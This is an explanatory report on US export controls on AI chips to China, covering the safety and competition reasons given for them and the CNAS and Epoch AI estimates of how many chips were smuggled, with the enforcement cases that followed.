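# Safety and Competition as Reasons for AI Chip Export Controls in the Work of the Center for a New American Security

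## What are the US controls on AI chips, and what two reasons are given for them?

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Under these rules, a company needs a government licence before it sends certain goods to certain countries or customers. Supporters give two reasons for the restrictions, and many hold both. One is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The other is to limit or delay access to the hardware behind AI systems that may help people build biological weapons or break into critical computer networks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has produced some of the most detailed research in this debate, including estimates of how many banned chips reach China anyway and proposals for stopping them.

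### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. The chips that come up repeatedly in the policy debate are the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell line, all from the American company Nvidia. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, distinguishes between using them for training, in which a developer builds a model by running vast amounts of data through it, and for inference, which is the continuing work of running the finished model for its users.

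Training and inference both take thousands of chips. A large training run needs on the order of 10^26 calculations, the threshold the US government chose in January 2025 when it first tried to control AI models themselves. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision common in training, so one chip would need some 3,200 years. Ten thousand chips would need 116 days at full speed, and since no cluster runs at full speed for long, developers use more. Inference is limited by memory as well as speed. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, while an H200 holds 141. One copy of the model therefore takes up eight chips, and a company with millions of users runs many copies.

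This computing power is called "compute," and it depends on how many chips a developer has and how fast they are. Chip inventories include both old and new products, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

A government that wants to hold back AI elsewhere can restrict chips more easily than ideas. Training methods can be copied for free and spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, while chips are physical objects that very few firms can make. American companies dominate the design of advanced AI chips, as Khawam sets out, while TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the machines used in chip factories. China can design respectable processors but cannot produce as many as its AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security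 adviser who argues for tight controls, calls this shortage the central bottleneck that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. Chinese engineers have said something similar. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 per cent at most, citing a lack of compute as the main reason.

Physical control still has gaps, and much of the history of the US rules concerns them. Chips are small and valuable, so they are worth smuggling. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. Designers can also build chips that fall just below the limits in the rules.

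### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act also lets BIS issue a final rule without first publishing a draft for comment, so policy can change within days.

BIS controls AI chips according to their performance, where they are going and who will own them. It measures performance mainly by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and selling advanced chips to any D:5 country requires a licence. So does selling them to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. A dealer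 in a third country also needs a licence to resell the chips to China.

Companies can still export a chip that requires a licence if officials approve the application, so the policy for reviewing applications matters as much as the requirement itself. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse nearly every application. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each one on its merits. Under a "presumption of approval", which now applies to most sales to the United Arab Emirates, they normally agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected such a change to bring 100 more applications a year, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

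### From October 2022 to December 2026

The first US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them, and set limits on a chip's processing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, which it sold legally to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that dropped the test of connection speed and so covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

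In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration greatly expanded the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the diffusion rule, extended licensing requirements to most of the world, sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from that May, but the same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

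The new administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell to China in exchange for a 15 per cent fee to the US government. Beijing told Chinese firms not to buy the chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. On 15 January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for it and comparable products case by case, instead of presuming denial, with conditions on quantity, customers and testing.

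It is hard to say how many chips were exported under this policy. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The two statements are compatible, since a company can hold a licence without shipping any chips, and both governments had reasons to slow deliveries.

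On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November. A supplier in any country now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H200s, to companies from China or another embargoed country. A cluster of that size would take about four years to do 10^26 calculations, so the threshold is far below the scale of a leading training run. If the data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. BIS reviews these applications case by case and exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and viewers.

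The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted (smuggled). In October, a Singaporean cloud company needed no licence to buy 1,000 H200s unless its owners were from China or another listed country. It now needs one unless it has an American parent and its supplier meets reporting requirements. BIS also formally repealed the diffusion rule. Its lawyers' interpretation of the older rules may matter as much. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports BIS's position that chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, or mainly for its remote use, have always needed a licence, and that firms which thought otherwise should report themselves.

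All this happened during a scandal at Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company under investigation for possible smuggling. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it. US officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The affair hardened opinion in Congress. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported in early December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a way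 to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines.

None of the three was law at that point, though Congress has passed the defence act every year for half a century. A Chinese company could still legally buy an H200 if BIS granted a licence. Nvidia had told investors that it no longer sold H200s in China, but it still earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October.

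### CNAS and its authors

CNAS works on defence and foreign policy. Its Technology and National Security programme and its Energy, Economics and Security programme share its ongoing work on chips. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), a newsletter issue on chips and export controls, gathered a report by Janet Egan on global compute, a brief by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist on smuggling, and commentary on the H20 decision. Others rely on CNAS's findings. Khawam first cites Egan and her CNAS colleague James Sanders when he reports doubts about whether anybody can enforce the conditions on H200 sales.

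CNAS takes no institutional positions and its authors speak for themselves, so Grunewald and Fist may not share Egan's arguments. The unsigned text around their work is weaker evidence of their views. The newsletter opens with "competition between the United States and China" and presents Egan's report as a case for preserving American leadership in AI, but that is an editor's summary, and its emphasis does not show why an author wants a rule.

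### The two reasons

The competition rationale for restricting chips is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, as measured by the gap between the best American and best Chinese systems. The safety rationale is to make dangerous capabilities arrive later or reach fewer people, whichever country is ahead. Dangerous capabilities are abilities of an AI system that could help cause mass harm, such as designing biological weapons, running cyberattacks or escaping human control. A rule that slowed China by one year and the United States by two would fail on competition grounds but might well succeed on safety grounds.

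Officials have relied on each reason at different times. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the diffusion rule as an attempt to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still giving access to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. That is close to the safety rationale. A year later, when BIS eased its restrictions on the H200, it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and described conditions to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. BIS did not cite the danger of any particular AI system as a reason.

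The competition rationale can support selling chips as well as withholding them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI who defended the sales, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips gives Washington leverage and is better than pushing Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. His critics also want the US to keep its lead, but they expect the extra compute to help Chinese developers more than dependence on Nvidia would hold them back. Sacks's argument is much less persuasive to people worried about dangerous capabilities, because a hazardous model is just as hazardous when it runs on American hardware.

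Statements about the November 2026 rule mix the two reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage in which BIS wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. BIS does not specify there whether it is concerned about what such a model could do or about who would own it. Johnson sees growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design behind the rule, but the passages he quotes mention neither. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, gave both reasons in one sentence of the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying the rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead.

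Chinese military use of AI chips can raise concerns about competition, safety, or both, so citing it alone leaves the reason for the controls unclear. It was the concern about the H200 that members of Congress from both parties raised most readily, and it has some basis. Reuters reported in November 2026 that a Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army had bought H200s the month before, despite being on a US blacklist. An army that uses AI to plan its supply routes gains on its rival but creates no new hazard for the rest of the world. If the same army has a model that can find and exploit flaws in a power grid, it has a capability that would also be dangerous in a criminal gang's hands. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", which combines both concerns because it involves a terrible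 weapon and a hostile owner.

Two questions help to tell which reason an author is relying on. The first is whether the author would still want the control if nothing China did could threaten America's position in AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, objects that the H200 rule's safeguards will neither stop China's AI industry from closing the gap nor keep the chips from China's military. If America's lead were secure, his objection about the industry would no longer apply, but much of his objection about the military would.

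The other question is whether the author's reason would also apply to an American or allied company that trained the same model. If the fear is a system that can design a pathogen, it should apply to a laboratory in California too. An export rule can't be expected to cover that laboratory, because BIS controls what leaves the country, but an author concerned with safety should still want something to cover it, whether testing before release, security standards or a limit on compute. The diffusion rule partly reflected this concern, since it applied to friendly countries and the parameters of American models. The H200 rule instead makes more compute for American developers a goal of the policy, by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order.

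Neither question is conclusive. A brief on smuggling may leave out American laboratories simply because they are not its subject, so the omission is weak evidence. The second question is harder to apply to an author who wants the lead for the sake of safety, on the theory that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down and test its systems. A secure lead would satisfy that author as much as one who wanted only to win. The two would differ in what they asked of American developers once the lead was secure.

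## How many AI chips were smuggled into China, on the CNAS estimate?

Restricting chip exports helps with safety or competition only if the chips stay out of China. Tim Fist, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, and Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have twice estimated how many are smuggled in. Nobody records smuggled goods, so they relied on news reports, online advertisements and assumptions about how a careful smuggler would behave. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

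### How a chip gets to China

One order shows the usual method. A company in eastern China was ready to pay $120 million for about 2,400 H100s, then the best AI chip Nvidia sold. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) retells the case from an investigation by The Information, a technology news site whose reporter interviewed eight smugglers and read procurement documents. A broker in Malaysia helped the buyer set up a shell company there, a firm that exists mainly to hide who owns it. He gave the shell a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The chips went to the data centre first and left for China some weeks later.

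Each step was meant to get past a particular check. At the time, an exporter needed no licence to send H100s to an ordinary Malaysian customer, but did need one if the customer's parent company was Chinese, so the shell company had to look Malaysian. The data centre was there so that Nvidia staff would find racks of servers in the right country when they visited. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit to check that the equipment was properly installed.

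Smaller dealers buy from distributors in Malaysia, Japan or Indonesia without going through a data centre, send the goods to Hong Kong, and take them over the border to Shenzhen. Some label the boxes as tea or toys. Some sell complete servers, which typically hold eight GPUs, and others sell single cards. Chinese shops also advertise Chinese-brand servers containing banned Nvidia chips, so some parts probably cross the border loose and are installed in China. Anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to unravel it.

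### The first estimate

Fist and Grunewald published their first figures in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), when there was little evidence. Reporters had found small lots of chips for sale in Shenzhen, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone with four H100s. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, or possibly a few thousand. The sellers seemed to be independent traders rather than state-backed networks, and some of the older A100s on offer may have entered China legally before the October 2022 ban.

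They also estimated that smugglers making a concerted effort could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, although the simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. For 2024 they gave a 50 per cent chance that such an effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips. The later median is 11 times as high, but that doesn't quite make the earlier figure a failed forecast, because it depended on the effort taking place.

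By then, the October 2023 ban on the A800 and H800 had made smuggled chips far more attractive than legal ones. In 2024, reporters at several newspapers had also found brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

### The evidence behind the second estimate

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had four kinds of evidence, and only two of them bear on quantity.

The first is precedent. Chinese traders have long moved American technology past export controls, often both into and out of China. According to Nikkei Asia's analysis of customs data, shipments of US chips from China and Hong Kong to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. These shipments were mostly ordinary chips leaving China, so they show that the trading networks exist and seldom face penalties, but they cannot be used to estimate how many AI chips came in.

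The second is incentive. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best one a Chinese company could legally import, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese design. They also count 22 notable models that Chinese developers built without foreign partners and whose training hardware is known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. That is good evidence of what developers prefer, though many of the other 20 may have been trained on Nvidia chips bought legally. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American investors in January 2025, trained them on H800s.

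Prices complicate the argument from incentive. In the cases Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips sold for a median of 1.3 times the manufacturer's price and arrived within weeks. If Chinese buyers were desperate and supply was scarce, the premium should have been much larger. The small premium could mean that smuggled chips were plentiful, or that demand was weaker than Grunewald and Fist believe, with many buyers content to use H20s, rent chips abroad, or rely on stock from before the ban.

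Press reports supply the first real quantities. Besides the Malaysian order, a broker told The New York Times of a shipment worth $103 million, and Singapore charged three men in early 2025 with fraud over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. One Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China, and the paper gives his guess considerable weight. The three largest orders in the reports, of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, total 9,200. The median estimate is about 15 times that, so nearly all of it is extrapolation, as the paper acknowledges.

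They also cite Nvidia's accounts, in which Singapore made up 18 per cent of revenue in the year to January 2025. The region has few AI companies, so they infer that a reasonable share of those chips was bound for China. An endnote gives Nvidia's explanation that customers used Singapore for billing and that less than 2 per cent of revenue came from chips shipped there. This greatly weakens the inference, because chips billed in Singapore may have gone to data centres elsewhere, including in the United States.

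For the fourth kind of evidence, the authors searched for H100s and H200s on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum that people use as an informal market, and on the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. After checking each result by hand, they had 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 GPUs for those offering servers and 400 for those offering cards. If every listing represented the average stock for its type, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or 98,400 chips, which the authors give as "around 100,000".

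This number is unreliable because sellers can claim any stock they like, several middlemen may advertise the same chips, and some of the goods are probably fake. The largest deals are also probably missing, since a buyer who wants thousands of chips is unlikely to look on a shopping site. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists, and the listings are convincing evidence of that.

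### How the model works

To get from this evidence to an annual figure, Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the estimate. They did this for two smuggling routes that they thought most likely to carry large volumes.

In pathway one, many vendors each use shell companies to buy modest quantities of chips from resellers. The total depends on the number of vendors and how much each sells. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 vendors openly advertising banned GPUs in July 2024, and its reporters made contact with 25 of them. CNAS's searches turned up a similar number. CNAS assumed the true number could be half or double that, and estimated 38 to 150 vendors with 90 per cent confidence. It assumed each vendor sold 17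 to 1,000 chips a month.

The middle of such wide ranges can be worked out by hand. When a quantity might be several times too high or too low, the natural midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the bottom times the top:

- vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- chips per vendor per month: √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130.4
- chips per year: 75.5 × 130.4 × 12 ≈ 118,000

With about 70 vendors, the middle of CNAS's range for sales per vendor gives 118,000 smuggled chips a year, close to the published median of 140,000. But the news reports CNAS collected gave an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, which is the very bottom of that range. At that rate, 70 vendors would bring in 14,000 chips a year.

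CNAS had reasons to assume more chips per vendor. Some vendors described monthly orders in the hundreds, single deals ran into the thousands, and professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. The stock claimed online also suggests a higher figure, since 98,400 chips among 70 vendors would be about 1,400 each at one time, seven times the reported annual average. Yet CNAS also accepts that reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, which means the typical vendor sells less than the reports imply. The estimate depends mostly on sales per vendor, and nobody has sales records from a representative one.

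Epoch AI reads the range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor as covering 95 per cent of the possibilities. On that reading, if the number of vendors and the sales per vendor both follow lognormal distributions (varying symmetrically in multiples), pathway one alone gives a 90 per cent range of about 19,000 to 745,000 chips. Almost all the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor, since the range would still be about 21,000 to 650,000 if there were known to be exactly 75 vendors. If every monthly figure from 17 to 1,000 were equally likely instead, the median would be about 508, and the annual total would rise to about 460,000.

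In the second pathway, which moves chips in bulk, smugglers run a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia, order chips from Nvidia or a server maker, and send part of the delivery on to China. Local demand for cloud computing provides the cover. Grunewald and Fist counted roughly ten suitable providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam and assumed that at most a quarter were fronts, giving a range of one to ten. Each would order between 10,000 and 100,000 GPUs a year, few enough to avoid press coverage. It would divert 40 to 99 per cent of them and keep the rest, because an empty data centre might be noticed for its low power use and lack of customers. The geometric midpoints give about three fronts, each ordering 32,000 chips and diverting 63 per cent, for a total of about 63,000 smuggled chips a year.

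The paper gives a 75 per cent chance that only pathway one was operating on a large scale in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both pathways were, and about a 5 per cent chance that its framework was wrong, which it models as random noise. Because pathway two appears in only one run in five, it raises the upper end of the estimate without changing the median much. The paper bases these weights on press reports, which were almost entirely about small dealers and are weak evidence about a method designed to avoid publicity.

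They also expected their method to make the estimate too high. They imagined how smuggling could succeed and put numbers on it, which they acknowledge probably understates the difficulties.

### The share of China's compute

For policy, the number of smuggled chips matters less than how much they add to China's total computing power. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. For inference compute, they estimate between 1 and 30 per cent, with a median of 6 per cent.

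CNAS compared the smuggled chips with legal imports and Chinese production. Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20s to China in 2024. Huawei had obtained between 2 and 3 million Ascend 910B dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) from TSMC. Huawei joins two of these dies to make one Ascend 910C, and CNAS assumed that three-quarters of the attempts succeed, which yields 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. It then added an estimate for the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The total therefore includes chips that Huawei could have made from its dies. If many of those dies were still unused at the end of 2024, the smuggled share of working hardware was higher than 10 per cent.

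The comparison between H20s and smuggled chips differs for training and inference because software uses a different share of each chip's speed in each task. An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's raw speed, but it has plenty of memory, which helps most in inference. The estimate assumes that developers use 80 per cent of an H20's speed in inference and only 12 per cent of an H100's. An H20 therefore does about 95 per cent as much inference as an H100, and a million H20s do far more than 140,000 smuggled chips. In training, the assumed shares are 60 per cent for the H20 and 40 per cent for the H100, so an H20 does only about a fifth as much as an H100.

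Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Both are for a year when Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China. Grunewald and Fist warned that the smuggled share might be much larger from 2025, after the US government stopped those sales.

### What prosecutors have found since

The largest case so far became public in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers worth billions of dollars to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor.

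The alleged method closely resembles the Malaysian order, but on a larger scale. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Liaw and Chang directed a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro. The servers went through Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors allege that when a US official came to inspect the servers in December 2025, Sun had helped set out dummies in their place. He later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating.

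Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, and that most of the rest did too. Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, so $510 million would be about 16,000 at the same average price. Even 16,000 chips is more than all 70 vendors would have sold in a year at the average rate in the press reports.

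This case looks much more like pathway two than pathway one, and prosecutors say it began around October 2023. If they are right, the route that Grunewald and Fist gave a one-in-five chance was open throughout 2024. That is a reason to think Grunewald and Fist's median is too low, though the conspirators allegedly shipped more over time, and a good part of the volume came in 2025.

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of Nvidia's November scandal, would fit pathway two even better, but the evidence is weaker. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. They may be in China or elsewhere. US officials began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. A joint government statement on the investigation, covered in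 Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* (November 2026), announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The same statement put the number of people charged with chip smuggling under the Trump administration at 17, in six investigations. Most of the other cases are small:

- In Texas, a Houston company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that officials seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Epoch AI's reading of the plea deal is that 1,776 H100s reached China.
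- In Florida, four people allegedly used a Tampa shell company to send 400 GPUs through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Courthouse News. Investigators stopped two more shipments.
- Another group allegedly tried to buy chips from a Californian company and send them through Thailand. The charges in US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concern the attempt, so they add nothing to a count of chips delivered.
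- In Taiwan, prosecutors accuse nine people of smuggling 74 servers to China and trying to send 56 more, which the coast guard seized. One defendant is an Nvidia manager. In NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, the company says it found no sign that he knew.

The Florida case offers a rare look at sales over a long period. The dates in the US Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* run from September 2023 to November 2025, so 400 chips works out to about 185 a year, close to the press average of 200. This is only one group that got caught, and its members were exporters rather than vendors inside China, so the case can't establish what a typical dealer sells. But it does show that the low figure is realistic for some smugglers.

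Nvidia's denials are little evidence for or against the estimate. In remarks prepared for lawmakers in December 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that prosecutors regard the company as a witness. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "wilful blindness" after the meeting. All of this concerns what Nvidia knew. Its statement could be entirely true even if 140,000 chips had gone to China through buyers who lied, which is how the known schemes worked.

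Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claimed in November 2026 that the newest models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers contain direct evidence that they were trained on Blackwell chips. According to Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), he argues that a model's starting values depend on the type of GPU that generated them, and that traces of this survive training. The claim needs independent checking. Even if it holds up, it would not show smuggling, because models that a Chinese company trained on Blackwells rented in Malaysia would carry the same traces.

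### Epoch AI's count

The most thorough attempt to check the CNAS figures came from Epoch AI in April 2026. It listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total was about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, because many were Blackwells, which are faster than the H100. Allegations involving Super Micro account for 141,000 H100-equivalents and those involving Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. Neither case has come to trial, and one has produced no charges.

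To estimate the total, Epoch AI discounted allegations that might be false or overstated, then allowed for undetected smuggling. It assumed a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These figures imply that the discounted allegations total roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents. With the same evidence, a detection rate of 10 per cent would give a total of 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 per cent would give about 160,000. Uncertainty about the detection rate affects Epoch AI's estimate much as uncertainty about sales per vendor affects the CNAS estimate.

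A second calculation used sales inside China. It multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, using the CNAS ranges for both in 2024, and allowed for chips that buyers imported without a dealer. The median was 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two calculations to get its published estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate would be roughly a third of all AI compute in China.

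The lower bound of that range may be too high. The two calculations had lower bounds of 180,000 and 230,000 chips, but the combined estimate has a lower bound of 290,000. As Epoch AI notes, averaging independent draws narrows a range because a very low draw from one calculation rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other. If both calculations are too high for a shared reason, the narrower range is misleading.

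The table compares the estimates, using Epoch AI's conversions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, got its estimate by projecting the CNAS figure forward to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median, chips | 90% range, chips | Median, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | 159,000 |
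| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 | 480,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement among the 2024 estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of Epoch AI's method uses the CNAS assumptions and ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result. Only the list of allegations is independent, and two cases whose chips went missing largely in 2025 dominate it. The list still makes the bottom of the CNAS range, 10,000 chips, hard to believe. The three big orders that reporters described in 2024 add up to 9,200 chips, so a total of 10,000 would mean that journalists had found nearly all the smuggling in the country. A total of 50,000 is much harder to rule out, because it would require only about 60 chips a month from each of 70 vendors, well within what the sellers described.

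## Which of the two reasons do the CNAS smuggling papers give?

In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald gave both safety and competition as reasons for keeping smuggled AI chips out of China, citing biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as China's ability to keep up with American laboratories. In June 2025, they left out biological weapons and cyberattacks but still cited, in a handful of sentences, China's military and intelligence projects and America's advantage in compute.

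### Before the first CNAS paper

The earliest text, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, is about China's armed forces. Foreign Policy published it in June 2023, and CNAS also posted it on its website. It opens with reports that blacklisted Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental. It argues that Washington should hold a "chokepoint" over supercomputing that matters to national security, and so make it harder for China to build "a new generation of dangerous military applications".

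This reason does not depend on the race, because a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory with these chips would worry American officials even if China had no hope of catching up in AI. It also does not apply to a company in California that buys the same chips, because the danger comes from who owns them. It is the usual argument for keeping military goods from a rival's army, and one can accept it without taking a view on how dangerous AI itself is.

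Grunewald went further in a study for his own institute, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), published on 4 October 2023, three weeks before the CNAS paper. He and Aird chose 25,000 chips a year as the point at which smuggling would partly void the controls, though they admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. They expected it to sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for about five years, and it was close to the number of A100s that OpenAI had reportedly used to train GPT-4. This threshold measures whether China can have a leading laboratory, regardless of what the laboratory's models can do.

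Grunewald and Aird also worried about smuggling to places other than China. They wrote that rogue states and "dangerous non-state actors" might want AI systems with biological, chemical or hacking abilities, and that some could manage with few chips by adapting a model they had bought or stolen from the West. Stopping this kind of smuggling could still be important, they thought, if the United States eased its restrictions on China. This is strong evidence of a safety rationale, because it is a reason to control where chips go that doesn't depend on the contest with China. They also thought that models posing "catastrophic risks" might become easier to build at a time when many more countries had the skills to build them. A registry of exported chips, they wrote, could among other benefits help governments set up international rules for AI.

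It is less clear whether this concern covered American developers. The papers are about exports, so the fact that they don't discuss domestic rules is weak evidence that it didn't. But the concern was about new entrants, and the papers don't address whether the same models would be worrying in the hands of the companies that already had the most chips.

It is unclear how far Fist shares these views. The recommendations came from a memo that he and Grunewald had circulated privately among policymakers, but Grunewald and Aird warn that the framing is theirs and that Fist may not endorse every detail.

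### The ceiling of tens or hundreds of chips

Three weeks later, in October 2023, Fist made similar arguments in a CNAS paper with Grunewald. They asked how many smuggled chips would be too many, so they had to say what harm the chips could do. They started from research on the risks of general-purpose AI systems and picked out two abilities that mattered for export controls: scientific work that could help make biological or chemical weapons, and autonomous cyberattacks. They did not mention AI escaping human control.

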